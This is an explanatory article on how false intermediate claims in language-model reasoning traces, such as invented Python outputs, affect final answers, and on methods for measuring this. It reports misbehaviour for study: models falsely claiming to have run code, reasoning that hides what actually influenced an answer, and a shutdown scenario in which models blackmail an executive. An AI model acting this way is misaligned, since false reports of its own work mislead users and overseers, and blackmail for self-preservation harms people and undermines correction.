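# Whether a language model's intermediate claims, including false ones, can improve its final answers

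## How earlier text changes a language model's answer

Language models often write out some working before they answer a question. This text, called a trace or chain of thought, becomes part of the input from which the model produces its final answer. Traces contain false statements, such as wrong facts, outputs of programs that never ran, and reports of checks that never took place. Correct answers sometimes follow these statements, and researchers disagree about how much the statements contribute.

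In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in simplest radical form. The model wrote a Python program, then the line "output: 10.816653826391969", and a little later the correct answer, 3√13. The output is right to sixteen digits, although the model had no code interpreter to run the program. It had predicted the number just as it predicted the rest of the text.

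It is hard to tell from reading whether the invented line helped. Right after it, the model worked out the distance again by hand, from √(36 + 81) to √117 to 3√13, and it might have done the same without the line. But the decimal might also have helped it get the second calculation right. Deciding between these requires comparing how likely the right answer was with the line in place and with other text there instead.

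### Each token becomes input for the next

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given a string of tokens, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one and appends it to the string, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer string. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for". In its diagram, the next word is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. After the software appends "all", the probability that "the" comes next rises to 0.77.

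A language model's answer depends on the text it has already written as well as on the question. If the model invents a code interpreter's output, such as "10.8166", the number has the same tokens as if a real interpreter had printed it, and no label marks it as unchecked. The model may have learned to give less weight to sentences that look wrong, but that adjustment also depends on the text.

A model can take earlier text as input and still give an answer that depends little on it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) reports that how much models rely on what they have written varies widely between tasks, from heavily to very little. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model, corrupted one step in each, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The model still reached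 the right answer in about 72% of 21,238 continuations.

### From a prompting trick to reasoning models

Users were the first to have language models write out their reasoning before answering. The bibliography *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists posts from 2020 by users who found that GPT-3 did better with an internal monologue. Researchers then tried "scratchpads" for intermediate computations, mainly on programs, according to *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). The technique got its current name and became widely used with *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022).

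They put a few worked examples into the prompt, eight for most of the arithmetic tests. One test question asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers. When the examples also showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models. Worked examples later turned out to be optional, since the instruction "Let's think step by step" can be enough, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023).

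In one control experiment by Wei and colleagues, the model gave its answer before its reasoning and did about as well as with no reasoning. Next-token prediction implies this result, since a sentence can affect only the tokens that come after it. In another, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, and this also brought almost no gain. This suggests that, for those models at least, the content of the reasoning mattered as well as its length.

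"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2022) examined 50 correct solutions by LaMDA 137B, a Google model, to school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset. The reasoning was sound in all but two, so false statements rarely came before correct answers. The sample is small and the model old, but the result gives a starting point.

Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, learn in training to write reasoning traces without prompting, and a single trace may run to thousands of tokens. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a sharp split over what this text does. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University compares it to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words barely matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the model reasons as a human would. If Kambhampati is right, a false sentence in the trace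 should often do little harm to the answer, but if Bubeck is right, it should usually do damage.

Outsiders cannot easily check this on the strongest systems, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw traces. Much of the evidence comes from smaller open models, and researchers on both sides of the debate told Quanta Magazine that negative findings on those models may not apply to the strongest ones.

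### What a statement has to do in order to help

Write q for the question, t for a trace and a for an answer. The probability that the model gives answer a is then

P(a | q) = Σₜ P(t | q) · P(a | q, t)

The probability that a model gives a particular answer after writing a trace is a sum over every trace it could write. Each term is the probability that the model writes that trace, multiplied by the probability of the answer given that trace. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) uses this sum as a basis for training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) also use it in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, and point out that it differs from the probability of the answer when the model writes no trace.

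As a hypothetical example of how the formula applies to false statements, suppose a model writes a made-up program output in 30% of its attempts at a question and gets 80% of those right. In the other 70% it works in prose and gets half right. Its overall accuracy is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59, compared with 0.50 if it always worked in prose, so the made-up output helps. Now suppose the model has a real interpreter and gets 95% right after a real output. Its accuracy after a made-up output is still 80%, which is 15 points lower than with the interpreter.

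A statement helps, then, only if the correct answer is more likely after it than after the alternative it is compared with. That alternative might be no text, filler text (tokens with no relevant content, such as a row of dots) or a true statement. A claim that a false statement "improves" answers means little unless we know which alternative the researchers used.

A similar sum applies in the middle of a trace. Let h be the text so far, s the statement and r whatever the model writes between s and the answer:

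P(a | q, h, s) = Σᵣ P(r | q, h, s) · P(a | q, h, s, r)

So s can affect the answer in two ways. It can change what the model writes next, or it can change the answer the model gives after the same later text. In the distance problem, an experimenter who deleted the invented output but kept the later calculation would probably see no effect, because that calculation already ends in 3√13. Deleting the output and having the model write everything after it again could give a different result.

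### What exactly is false

An intermediate claim is any statement in the trace that can be true or false. It has false content if it is wrong about the problem or the world. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 when it is 13, then uses 13 without stating the correction and gets the right perimeter.

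The invented program output is a different kind of falsehood, a false action report, which is a claim that the model did something it did not do. The reported result can still be correct, as 10.8166 was, or it can be wrong too. When asked for 999 in base six, Qwen2.5-Math-7B again wrote a program that nobody ran, invented the output 4323, and gave that as its answer. The correct value is 4343.

Interpretability researchers have also looked inside a model for evidence of false action reports. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's model Claude had to find the cosine of a large number and claimed to have run a calculation. The researchers found no internal evidence of one, but their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. They therefore could not rule out a calculation, whereas a model without an interpreter cannot have run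 a Python program.

A language model may falsely claim to have run a program but still report the correct result. If its final answer is then correct, that doesn't show that the false claim helped, because any benefit may have come from having the correct number earlier in the text. In that case, "the distance is about 10.8166" would work as well as "output: 10.8166".

If a model gives a false account of how it reached an answer after giving that answer, the account could not have influenced it. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the 1, but internally it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a precise calculation of the last digit.

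A model's written reasoning can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true. Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, then checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned using them. Barez and colleagues report rates of about 25% for Claude and 39% for R1. These experiments tested whether the reasoning disclosed what influenced the answer. They did not test whether it improved the answer, and reasoning can do one without the other.

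One test from Barez and colleagues does apply here. They count a step as causally irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. Similarly, a statement is load-bearing if changing or removing it changes the answer, and inert otherwise.

### Ways a false statement can come before a correct answer

- It can supply a useful hint, when an invented fact or figure happens to point towards the answer.
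- It can hold partial work, since a line with an error in it may still contain values or a plan that later steps need.
- It can switch the model into a better method, as when starting a program leads to more orderly steps than prose would.
- It can merely add tokens, which give the model more computation before it has to answer, whatever the tokens mean.
- It can have no effect, because the answer was already settled or because later text ignores the statement.

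The opposite case is the familiar one, in which the false statement misleads the model into a wrong answer.

One sentence may do several of these things. The hypotenuse of 16 is wrong, but Barez and colleagues regard the step as scaffolding for the conclusion because calculating the perimeter does require a hypotenuse. There is also direct evidence that some steps have no effect. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) covers 314 traces with steps that it labels "confabulated", meaning that they look like reasoning but come after the model has committed to an answer. The committed answer never changed during those steps. More generally, a confabulation is a plausible statement that a model produces without grounds and presents as fact, and it can turn out to be true.

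*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) values each step by how much it affects the final answer, and gives two reasons why a step may add nothing: the outcome is already determined, or the step contains nothing useful. Only the second is a flaw in the step. The same sentence could have no effect on an easy question but matter on a hard one.

Jia and Mu's results fit that expectation. The corrupted step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K and in 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks. However, they used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so a false step could not have improved the answer.

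### Occurring with correct answers and causing them

The share of correct answers that follow a false statement is a poor measure of whether the statement helps, because it also depends on how often the model makes such statements. In the invented example, the model makes up an output 30% of the time. If it were right half the time whether or not it did so, made-up outputs would still precede 30% of its correct answers. With the earlier figures of 80% accuracy with a made-up output and 50% without, the share is 0.24 / 0.59, or about 41%. Only the rise from 30% to 41% reflects an advantage.

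When researchers pool many questions, a real difference in accuracy can have another cause. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right more often when it wrote code, and that it stopped writing code when they retold some of the same problems as stories. The wording of a question therefore affects whether the model invents an output, and wording that resembles the training data may also make the question easier to answer for unrelated reasons.

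Memory is one such reason. The distance problem comes from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of these problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. A model that has seen a problem may also have seen its solution, in which case both the invented output and the correct answer could come from memory, without either causing the other. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain everything, because the model also solved versions of the base-six problem with new numbers.

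To avoid these difficulties, an experimenter can keep the question and the earlier text fixed, change only the statement, and compare what follows. Language models suit this experiment unusually well because they compute their probabilities from the preceding text. A sentence that the experimenter inserts therefore has the same effect as the identical sentence written by the model.

The weak point of Jia and Mu's experiment is its choice of inserted sentences. They concede that no model spontaneously writes some of these false steps, such as a flat assertion that a wrong option is clearly right. The probability of a model writing such text, P(t | q), is close to zero, so the text contributes almost nothing to the accuracy of a model that writes its own traces, however strongly it affects the answer in the experiment.

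## Measuring a statement's effect with token probabilities

A researcher can measure the effect of editing one statement by comparing the probability the model gives the correct answer before and after the edit. The model gives every answer a probability, including answers it would never have chosen. Some researchers also examine the model's internal activations, but this method needs only the output probabilities.

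### The basic procedure

The basic measurement uses teacher forcing. The researcher feeds the model a fixed text that already contains the answer, and reads the probability the model gives to each answer token, without letting it write its own. The steps are:

1. Choose a question q, the trace so far h, and the correct answer a.
2. Add the statement s after h, then a cue such as "The answer is", then the answer.
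3. Take the natural logarithm of each answer token's probability and add these up. The total is the log-probability of the answer. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the likelier the answer.
4. Put another text s′ in place of s, leave everything else alone, and read the log-probability again.
5. Subtract the reading with s′ from the reading with s.

Δ log p = log P(a | q, h, s) − log P(a | q, h, s′)

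A positive result means the correct answer is more likely after s than after s′. A difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so +0.693 means the correct answer is twice as likely after s as after s′, and −0.693 means it is half as likely.

Suppose the answer 3√13 takes three tokens. The model gives "3" a probability of 0.80, "√" a probability of 0.90 after "3", and "13" a probability of 0.95 after "3√". The whole answer then has probability 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.684, and its log-probability is −0.380.

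The measured effect of a statement depends on where in the trace the researcher asks for the answer. Asking right after the statement shows how it changes the answer the model would give if it had to stop there. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a version of this method in which the software ends the model's thinking after each step, adds the opening of an answer and lets the model finish it. If the researcher keeps the rest of the original trace and asks at the end, a statement can look useless, as the invented output in the distance problem probably would. Neither measurement includes any effect the statement has by changing what the model writes next.

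### Long answers and equivalent answers

Long answers have low probabilities because more token probabilities are multiplied together, and small changes add up over more tokens. Researchers therefore often divide the answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, measure how much each step of a trace changes the correct answer's average log-probability per token. They use this change in training to give more credit to steps that move the model towards the correct answer.

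A per-token figure can look smaller than the effect it describes. A change of −0.01 in log probability per token adds up to −0.4 over a 40-token answer, which cuts the answer's probability by about a third. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports its chemistry measurements per token, for answers such as strings of symbols that describe molecules, so the effects may be larger than they look. An average also hides which tokens changed. In 3√13, almost all of the change might be in the probability of "13", with hardly any in that of "√".

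A correct answer may have several forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5. If a statement makes the model more likely to write decimals, the probability of "1/2" falls and the statement looks harmful, even though the model is no more likely to be wrong. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in its definitions by adding up the probabilities of all valid answers. This sum is easy to compute for multiple-choice questions but hard for open-ended ones.

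### The correct answer and the model's own answer

Some methods score the model's final answer, whether or not it is correct. In *STEP*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut a finished trace after each step, ask the model for an answer, and read the probabilities of the multiple-choice options. They rescale these to add up to one, so a statement that only makes the model less likely to answer with a letter doesn't change the score.

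The method is meant to estimate whether an answer is right without an answer key, and it is somewhat useful for that. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, its best version scored 75.9 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A measure of uncertainty taken from the final output alone scored 54.0.

The probability a model gives its own answer can't show whether a statement improved that answer. It measures how certain the model is, and a model can be certain of a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 and two wrong answers 0.50 and 0.10, and after some statement these become 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05. The model is now less likely to be right, even though its entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, has fallen from 0.94 to 0.61.

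Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues proved that a model's uncertainty can fall without progress towards the correct answer. They also tested how often falling uncertainty accompanied progress in sixteen models. The link was unreliable in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or to reason. Further training generally strengthened it, but it could weaken again on problems too hard for the model. So a rise in a model's confidence after a false statement on a hard question is poor evidence that the statement helped.

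### A worked example

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of the Australian state that contains Ballarat?" The answer is Melbourne. The model writes "Ballarat is a suburb of Melbourne", which is false because Ballarat is a separate city about a hundred kilometres away. A true counterpart is "Ballarat is a city west of Melbourne". The researcher reads the token probabilities right after the statement. The probabilities below are invented.

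| Text before the answer | Probability of "Melbourne" | Log-probability | Δ log p of the false statement against this text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 0.40 | −0.916 | +0.318 |
| Filler text of equal length | 0.42 | −0.868 | +0.270 |
| The true statement | 0.60 | −0.511 | −0.087 |
| The false statement | 0.55 | −0.598 | |

The false statement makes the correct answer 1.375 times as likely as silence does, 1.31 times as likely as filler does, and 0.92 times as likely as the truth does. A researcher could therefore correctly report that the false statement helped or that it did harm, depending on whether they compared it with silence or with the truth.

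Comparison with the filler row also shows that about 0.05 of the 0.318 gain over silence comes from the extra tokens and about 0.27 from the content. The useful part of the content seems to be the mention of Melbourne, which the false statement shares with the true one. The mistake about the suburb reduces the gain by 0.087.

The true statement used for comparison should also name the answer. "Ballarat is a city in Victoria" is also true, but it doesn't mention Melbourne, so comparing the false statement with it would mix the effect of the falsehood with the effect of naming the answer. If the model doesn't know where Ballarat is, saying nothing or making another guess is a more realistic alternative than writing the true statement.

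Testing a false report of an action, such as running a program, requires different comparisons from testing false content. In the distance problem, replacing "output: 10.8166" with "the distance is about 10.8166" removes only the claim that a program ran, while replacing it with "output: 10.9166" keeps that claim but makes the number wrong. If only the wrong number lowers the probability of 3√13, then the model's answer depended on the number and not on the claim that a program ran.

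### Counting changed answers

A cruder test, which needs no probabilities, is to edit the trace, have the model answer again, and count how often its answer changes. The model often decodes greedily, always picking the most likely next token, so that random sampling doesn't affect the result. Li and colleagues use this test alongside log-probabilities.

A flip test detects only changes in which answer comes first. Suppose Sydney is the only other answer the model considers in the Ballarat example. With no statement, Sydney leads Melbourne by 0.60 to 0.40, so the model is wrong. Melbourne leads after either statement, so a flip test would rate the false statement as highly as the true one. When there are only two possible answers, a drop in one answer's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 causes a flip even though Δ log p is only −0.04, while a drop from 0.95 to 0.55 causes no flip even though Δ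 log p is −0.55.

Li and colleagues, like Jia and Mu, begin with questions the model got right, so their test can detect damage but not improvement. To find false statements that help, a researcher has to include questions the model got wrong and count how many answers flip from wrong to right. The test also needs a control, since harmless edits flip some answers too. For theirs, Li and colleagues replace a term with a synonym and count the flips.

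### Continuing the trace many times

A statement may affect the final answer mostly through the text the model writes after it. To measure this, researchers cut a reasoning trace at some point, have the model continue it many times, and count how often the final answer is correct. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this success rate the potential of the partial trace and estimates it from 128 continuations.

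The change in potential across a statement compares the potential after it with the potential just before it, which is an average over everything the model might write next, weighted by probability. If the figures in the Ballarat example are success rates, and the model writes the true statement half the time, the false one 30% of the time and nothing the remaining 20%, the potential beforehand is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.545. The false statement raises it to 0.55, so it is about as good as what this model typically writes at that point.

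Bachmann and colleagues measured potential on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from an American school mathematics competition. They kept only traces that ended in the right answer, on problems the model did not always solve, and divided each trace into 20 pieces. They then looked for four patterns:

- An "insight" is a rise of at least 40 percentage points over one piece, not counting the end of the trace.
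- A "tangent" is a fall of at least 30 points, over one piece or several.
- A "late spike" means that the potential was still below 5% just before the end.
- A "monotone" trace never falls by more than 10 points from one piece to the next.

| Share of traces with | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an insight | 40% | 62% | 46% | 37% | 55% | 36% |
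| a tangent | 5% | 9.5% | 33% | 40% | 41% | 18% |
| a late spike | 20% | 14% | 6% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| a monotone course | 45% | 42% | 15% | 17% | 15% | 36% |

Even among traces that ended correctly, fewer than half made steady progress in each of the six models. Much of the progress came in sudden jumps, and some traces regressed a lot before recovering.

In individual traces, a step's effect depends only loosely on whether it is true. On a geometry problem, Qwen2.5-7B applied a standard inequality that gives only a loose bound in that case. Bachmann and colleagues do not consider the step necessarily wrong, but the potential dropped sharply after it. The potential recovered when the model stated that two unknowns had to be equal and then found the root of a cubic equation. In another trace, the potential jumped at the word "corresponding", which is neither true nor false. Bachmann and colleagues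 suspect that the word led the model to write down actual values. Without it, the model continued with unnecessary calculations and got the values wrong.

The traces also include false steps. Llama-3.1-8B overlooked that 17 is odd, which lowered the potential slightly, and later corrected itself. Late spikes usually came from guesses. In one trace by Qwen3-0.6B, the potential stayed flat until the model guessed 80, which happened to be right, so the earlier text had not made the correct answer more likely. The four patterns do not separate true steps from false ones, so the percentages don't show how often a false statement raised the potential.

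Bachmann and colleagues also tracked how often continuations reached the original trace's answer, whether right or wrong. Right answers were not always more stable than wrong ones, which suggests that models can settle on a wrong answer early.

Resampling takes a lot of compute, and its estimates are noisy. With 128 continuations, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. Distinguishing 55% from 60% at two standard errors would take about 780 continuations from each version of the text. For a trace of 10,000 tokens, 128 continuations from each of 15 points come to about 9.6 million tokens. Teacher forcing needs only a single pass and has no sampling error, but it leaves out whatever the model would have written next.

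### Information gain per step

An early formal treatment of these measurements came from Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*. They wanted to find faulty steps without paying people to label them. Write Xⱼ for the trace up to and including step j, and Y for the correct answer. The information gain of step j is

E[log p(Y | Xⱼ)] − E[log p(Y | Xⱼ₋₁)]

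where E stands for an average over many problems. This is the average Δ log p of a step compared with silence. To estimate it, Ton and colleagues trained a second model to predict the correct answer from partial traces, and used that model's probabilities.

They assume that a correct step adds information about the answer. They also assume that once a model reaches a necessary step it has not learned to do, neither that step nor any later one adds information. They expect an incorrect step to have zero gain, even when the final answer is right.

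Ton and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B two numbers, x and y, and asked for 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y. The model got these right 80%, 98% and 42% of the time, and the information gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027. The gain was lowest for the final addition, the step the model most often got wrong. Only 1.2% of the samples had a wrong intermediate step and a right final answer, and Ton and colleagues concluded that such cases hardly affected their method.

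We can infer little about other tasks from that 1.2%, because such cases are almost impossible in this one. The final sum uses both intermediate results, so an error in either makes it wrong unless the model ignores the error or makes another that cancels it. A false statement can more easily help with a factual question. For example, "Ballarat is a suburb of Melbourne" is wrong but can still lead the model to the right city.

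The assumption fails in the Ballarat example. The false statement has a gain of +0.318 over silence, compared with +0.405 for the true one. A rule that flags a step as wrong when its gain is zero or less would miss the false statement. It could also flag a correct step that doesn't help reach the answer, like the inequality in the geometry problem. Ton and colleagues' theorem concerns steps a model has not learned to do, and one invented false statement does not refute it. But they also apply the measure to single steps in single traces, and the example is a real difficulty for that use.

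They also applied the method to PRM800K, a set of model-written solutions to competition problems in which people had marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral. The average gain in the right answer's probability, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 0.168 for correct steps, −0.011 for neutral ones and 0.058 for incorrect ones. Incorrect steps therefore helped slightly on average, about a third as much as correct ones. Because the baseline was no step at all, some of this gain may come from extra length or from true parts of the steps. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that wrong steps add nothing. On a balanced mix of correct and incorrect steps, the method classified 74% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

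More basically, a false statement can still carry information. If a model always reports exactly twice the true value, every report is false, but anyone who knows the pattern can recover the truth. A second model trained on such traces could learn to halve the number, so the step would be very informative for its predictions. The model that wrote the step might use the number as if it were correct and reach a wrong answer.

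The gain therefore depends on which model's probabilities the researcher uses. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which evaluates models that answer questions about audio, scores their reasoning with a separate small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so its figures describe how the text affects that small model. There is some reason to expect similar effects across models, since Bachmann and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B solved more problems when they gave it as little as the first 20% of a stronger model's trace. But that result concerns help from a stronger model, and a false statement might mislead a small model without misleading the model that wrote it.

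### Ways to get a misleading result

As in Jia and Mu's experiment, the inserted statement may be one the model would never write. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in a scenario where a model, acting as an email assistant, learns that it faces shutdown and can blackmail an executive. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the traces of four reasoning models. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other traces had effects close to zero. The effects were much larger when the researchers had the model continue from the same point many times and picked a continuation with the same meaning, and some of these continuations removed the blackmail entirely. Using the model's own log-probabilities to help choose inserted sentences did not make them as effective as the model's continuations.

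An experimenter who writes a false statement by hand may therefore find no effect where the model's own version would have had one. This problem seems smaller in mathematics, where the model ignored 9% of handwritten insertions and 32% of resampled ones. In the blackmail scenario, it ignored 25% of handwritten insertions and 11% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. However, resampled sentences still had a slightly larger average effect in mathematics when the effect was measured by rating changes in the nearby text.

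A trace can also state the same information more than once. If it gives the length of a side in two places, changing only one might not affect the answer, although changing both would make it wrong. Testing each mention separately would then fail to show that the answer depends on the length. A model may also write deleted content again later. Macar and colleagues handle this by resampling until the content no longer reappears, and they call the number of attempts this takes the content's resilience. In the blackmail scenario, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

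Errors also carry over from step to step. *InfoDensity* (2026) compares how much correct and incorrect steps reduce a model's uncertainty, and excludes everything after the first incorrect step so that earlier mistakes do not distort later measurements. Zhou, Wang and colleagues point out that all the reasoning after a step can depend on it even when the step is incorrect, so they measure how much later text depends on a step separately from whether the step brings the correct answer closer.

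Probabilities near 1 leave little room for improvement. If the correct answer already has probability 0.98, even a perfect hint can add only 0.02 to its log-probability, while a misleading statement that halves the probability subtracts 0.69. An average over easy questions will therefore tend to show harm or no effect. Very low probabilities can make a small gain look large, because a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the log-probability but raises accuracy by less than one percentage point. Studies should report the probabilities themselves along with the changes in log-probability.

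An edit may also change more than a statement's truth. Replacing a program's output with a sentence changes the format, and a correction is often longer than the error it replaces. Filler text of equal length controls for the number of tokens but not for style. *IG-Search* (2026), which measures how much search results help a model, uses a closer control. It compares the real documents with an average over random ones, so both sides of the comparison contain documents. A study of false statements could similarly use statements from unrelated traces as the control.

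Finally, choosing traces by their outcome makes steps look better than they are. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success, and its next step raises this to 90% half the time and lowers it to 10% the other half. On average, the step doesn't change the chance of success. But 90% of the successful traces had the step that raised the chance to 90%, so the average potential after the step in those traces is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Bachmann and colleagues prove more generally that in traces that end correctly, the average potential never falls from one token to the next. For the same reason, a collection of false statements taken from correct traces will contain too many harmless ones.

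### Why most measurements use open-weight models

A researcher measuring Δ log p must be able to insert text into the model's trace and read the probability of an answer the model may not have chosen. This is straightforward with open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with enough computing power can run them. It is rarely possible with the leading companies' systems, because outsiders usually can't see the raw traces or the full probabilities. Resampling or counting flips doesn't require probabilities, but the researcher must still make the model continue from an edited trace.

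Ton and colleagues ran into this limit with PRM800K. A version of GPT-4 had written the solutions, and its base model was not public, so they could not have it continue the partial traces for comparison.

Some of the open models in these experiments are large. Macar and colleagues used models with up to 235 billion parameters and a version of DeepSeek's R1. But a stronger model may be better at spotting a false statement in its own trace, or may need the statement less, so the size of an effect in an 8-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to its size in other models.

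*Stepwise-Querying* (2026) tests a stronger model's written explanations without needing that model's probabilities. It gives the explanations to a smaller model with fixed parameters and counts how often the smaller model completes the step correctly. This can show which explanations help the smaller model, but not whether they affected the stronger model's own answers.

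## Programs that were never run and the outputs invented for them

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes programs that nobody runs. Shao and colleagues found Python in 65.0% of its answers to MATH-500, and they call this code reasoning. They mainly wanted to explain why training made the model better at mathematics even when the rewards had nothing to do with right answers. Code reasoning was part of their explanation, which they tested by making several models write more or less code.

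### Three invented outputs

In the distance problem, the model invented the output 10.816653826391969. The exact distance, √117, is 10.816653826391968 to fifteen decimal places, but Python prints a 9 at the end because it stores numbers in binary and rounds them slightly. The model reproduced this rounding error, so it was probably recalling what Python prints for √117 rather than calculating the root digit by digit.

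In two other examples, the answer depended on the output to very different degrees. In one, the model was asked to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. It worked out in prose that the distance is 3 and the angle is π/2, then wrote a program to confirm this. The invented output gives the angle as 1.5707963267948966, which is correct but probably added nothing.

In the base-six problem, the model described the method and wrote the program but did none of the divisions itself. It invented an incorrect output, 4323, and copied it into its answer. When Shao and colleagues changed 999 to 1000 or 100, it invented the correct outputs, 4344 and 244, and copied those. The model had no other result to use, so the invented output almost certainly determined the answer each time.

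When the model answered a story version of the same problem in prose, without code, the results reversed. It converted 999 correctly and got 100 wrong. These are single answers, so we can't tell from them which method is better.

### Accuracy with and without code

On MATH-500, the model was right in 60.9% of its answers with code and 28.0% of those without. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, gives the second figure as 28.0% in its text and 35.0% in one table, while an appendix has 64% with code and 29% without. The 28.0% is almost certainly correct, because 65% of the answers had code, and weighting the two rates by their shares gives 49.4%, the model's overall accuracy. Using 35.0% instead would give 51.8%. A chart that breaks down the 500 problems also implies 198 right answers out of 325 with code and 49 out of 175 without.

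The model may have used code on easier problems, so this gap doesn't show that code helped. Shao and colleagues therefore forced eight models to begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." They tested the two mathematical Qwen models, general Qwen models, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Overall accuracy | Accuracy with the forced opening |
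|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | – | 3.0% | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | – | 9.0% | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | 36.8% | 15.2% |
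| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | 36.8% | 8.2% |

The opening added 15.0 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 24.2 for the 1.5B version. Easier problems can't explain much of the larger model's gap between code and prose. With the forced opening, it solved 322 problems. If these included 198 of the 325 it had previously answered with code, it also solved 124 of the other 175, or 71%, compared with 28% in prose.

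The same sentence lowered Llama3.2-3B-Instruct's score by 28.6 points. That model never wrote code unprompted, so the opening probably pushed it into a method it hadn't practised. The 19.4-point loss for Qwen2.5-7B is harder to explain. It already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, so the opening could move at most 7.8% of them from prose to code. Even if it had got all of those wrong, its score would have fallen by only about 5 points. Most of the loss must therefore have come from problems where it would have used code anyway. Perhaps it now started programming before reasoning through the problem.

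Another result from Shao and colleagues makes the 15-point gain look less impressive. When they replaced the standard prompt with "lorem ipsum", the mock Latin designers use as filler, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 68.8%, more than with the Python opening. With three ordinary prompts, it scored between 55.8% and 63.2%. They note that random text doesn't always help, and they don't report how often the model wrote code after the mock Latin. Still, the model evidently did especially badly with the standard prompt, and the Python opening had no advantage over this particular filler text.

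### Rewarding code and forbidding it

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. The score usually depends only on the final answer. Shao and colleagues instead rewarded any response that contained the word "python", whether or not its final answer was right. Within 20 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code in more than 99% of its responses, and its accuracy rose at least as much as with the forced opening. Models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family gained little.

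Forbidding code gave mixed results. Shao and colleagues combined other rewards with a rule that any answer containing "python" received no reward. Rewarding the model for putting its final answer in a box had raised accuracy by 13.8 points on its own, but it stopped helping when code was forbidden. Rewarding it for matching an answer known to be wrong had raised accuracy by 24.1 points, and this worked just as well on MATH-500 without code. On harder competition problems, the gains from this second reward were smaller without code but did not disappear. OLMo2-7B-SFT, which is worse at mathematics when it writes code, got worse when trained on either reward alone but improved when either was combined with the ban on code.

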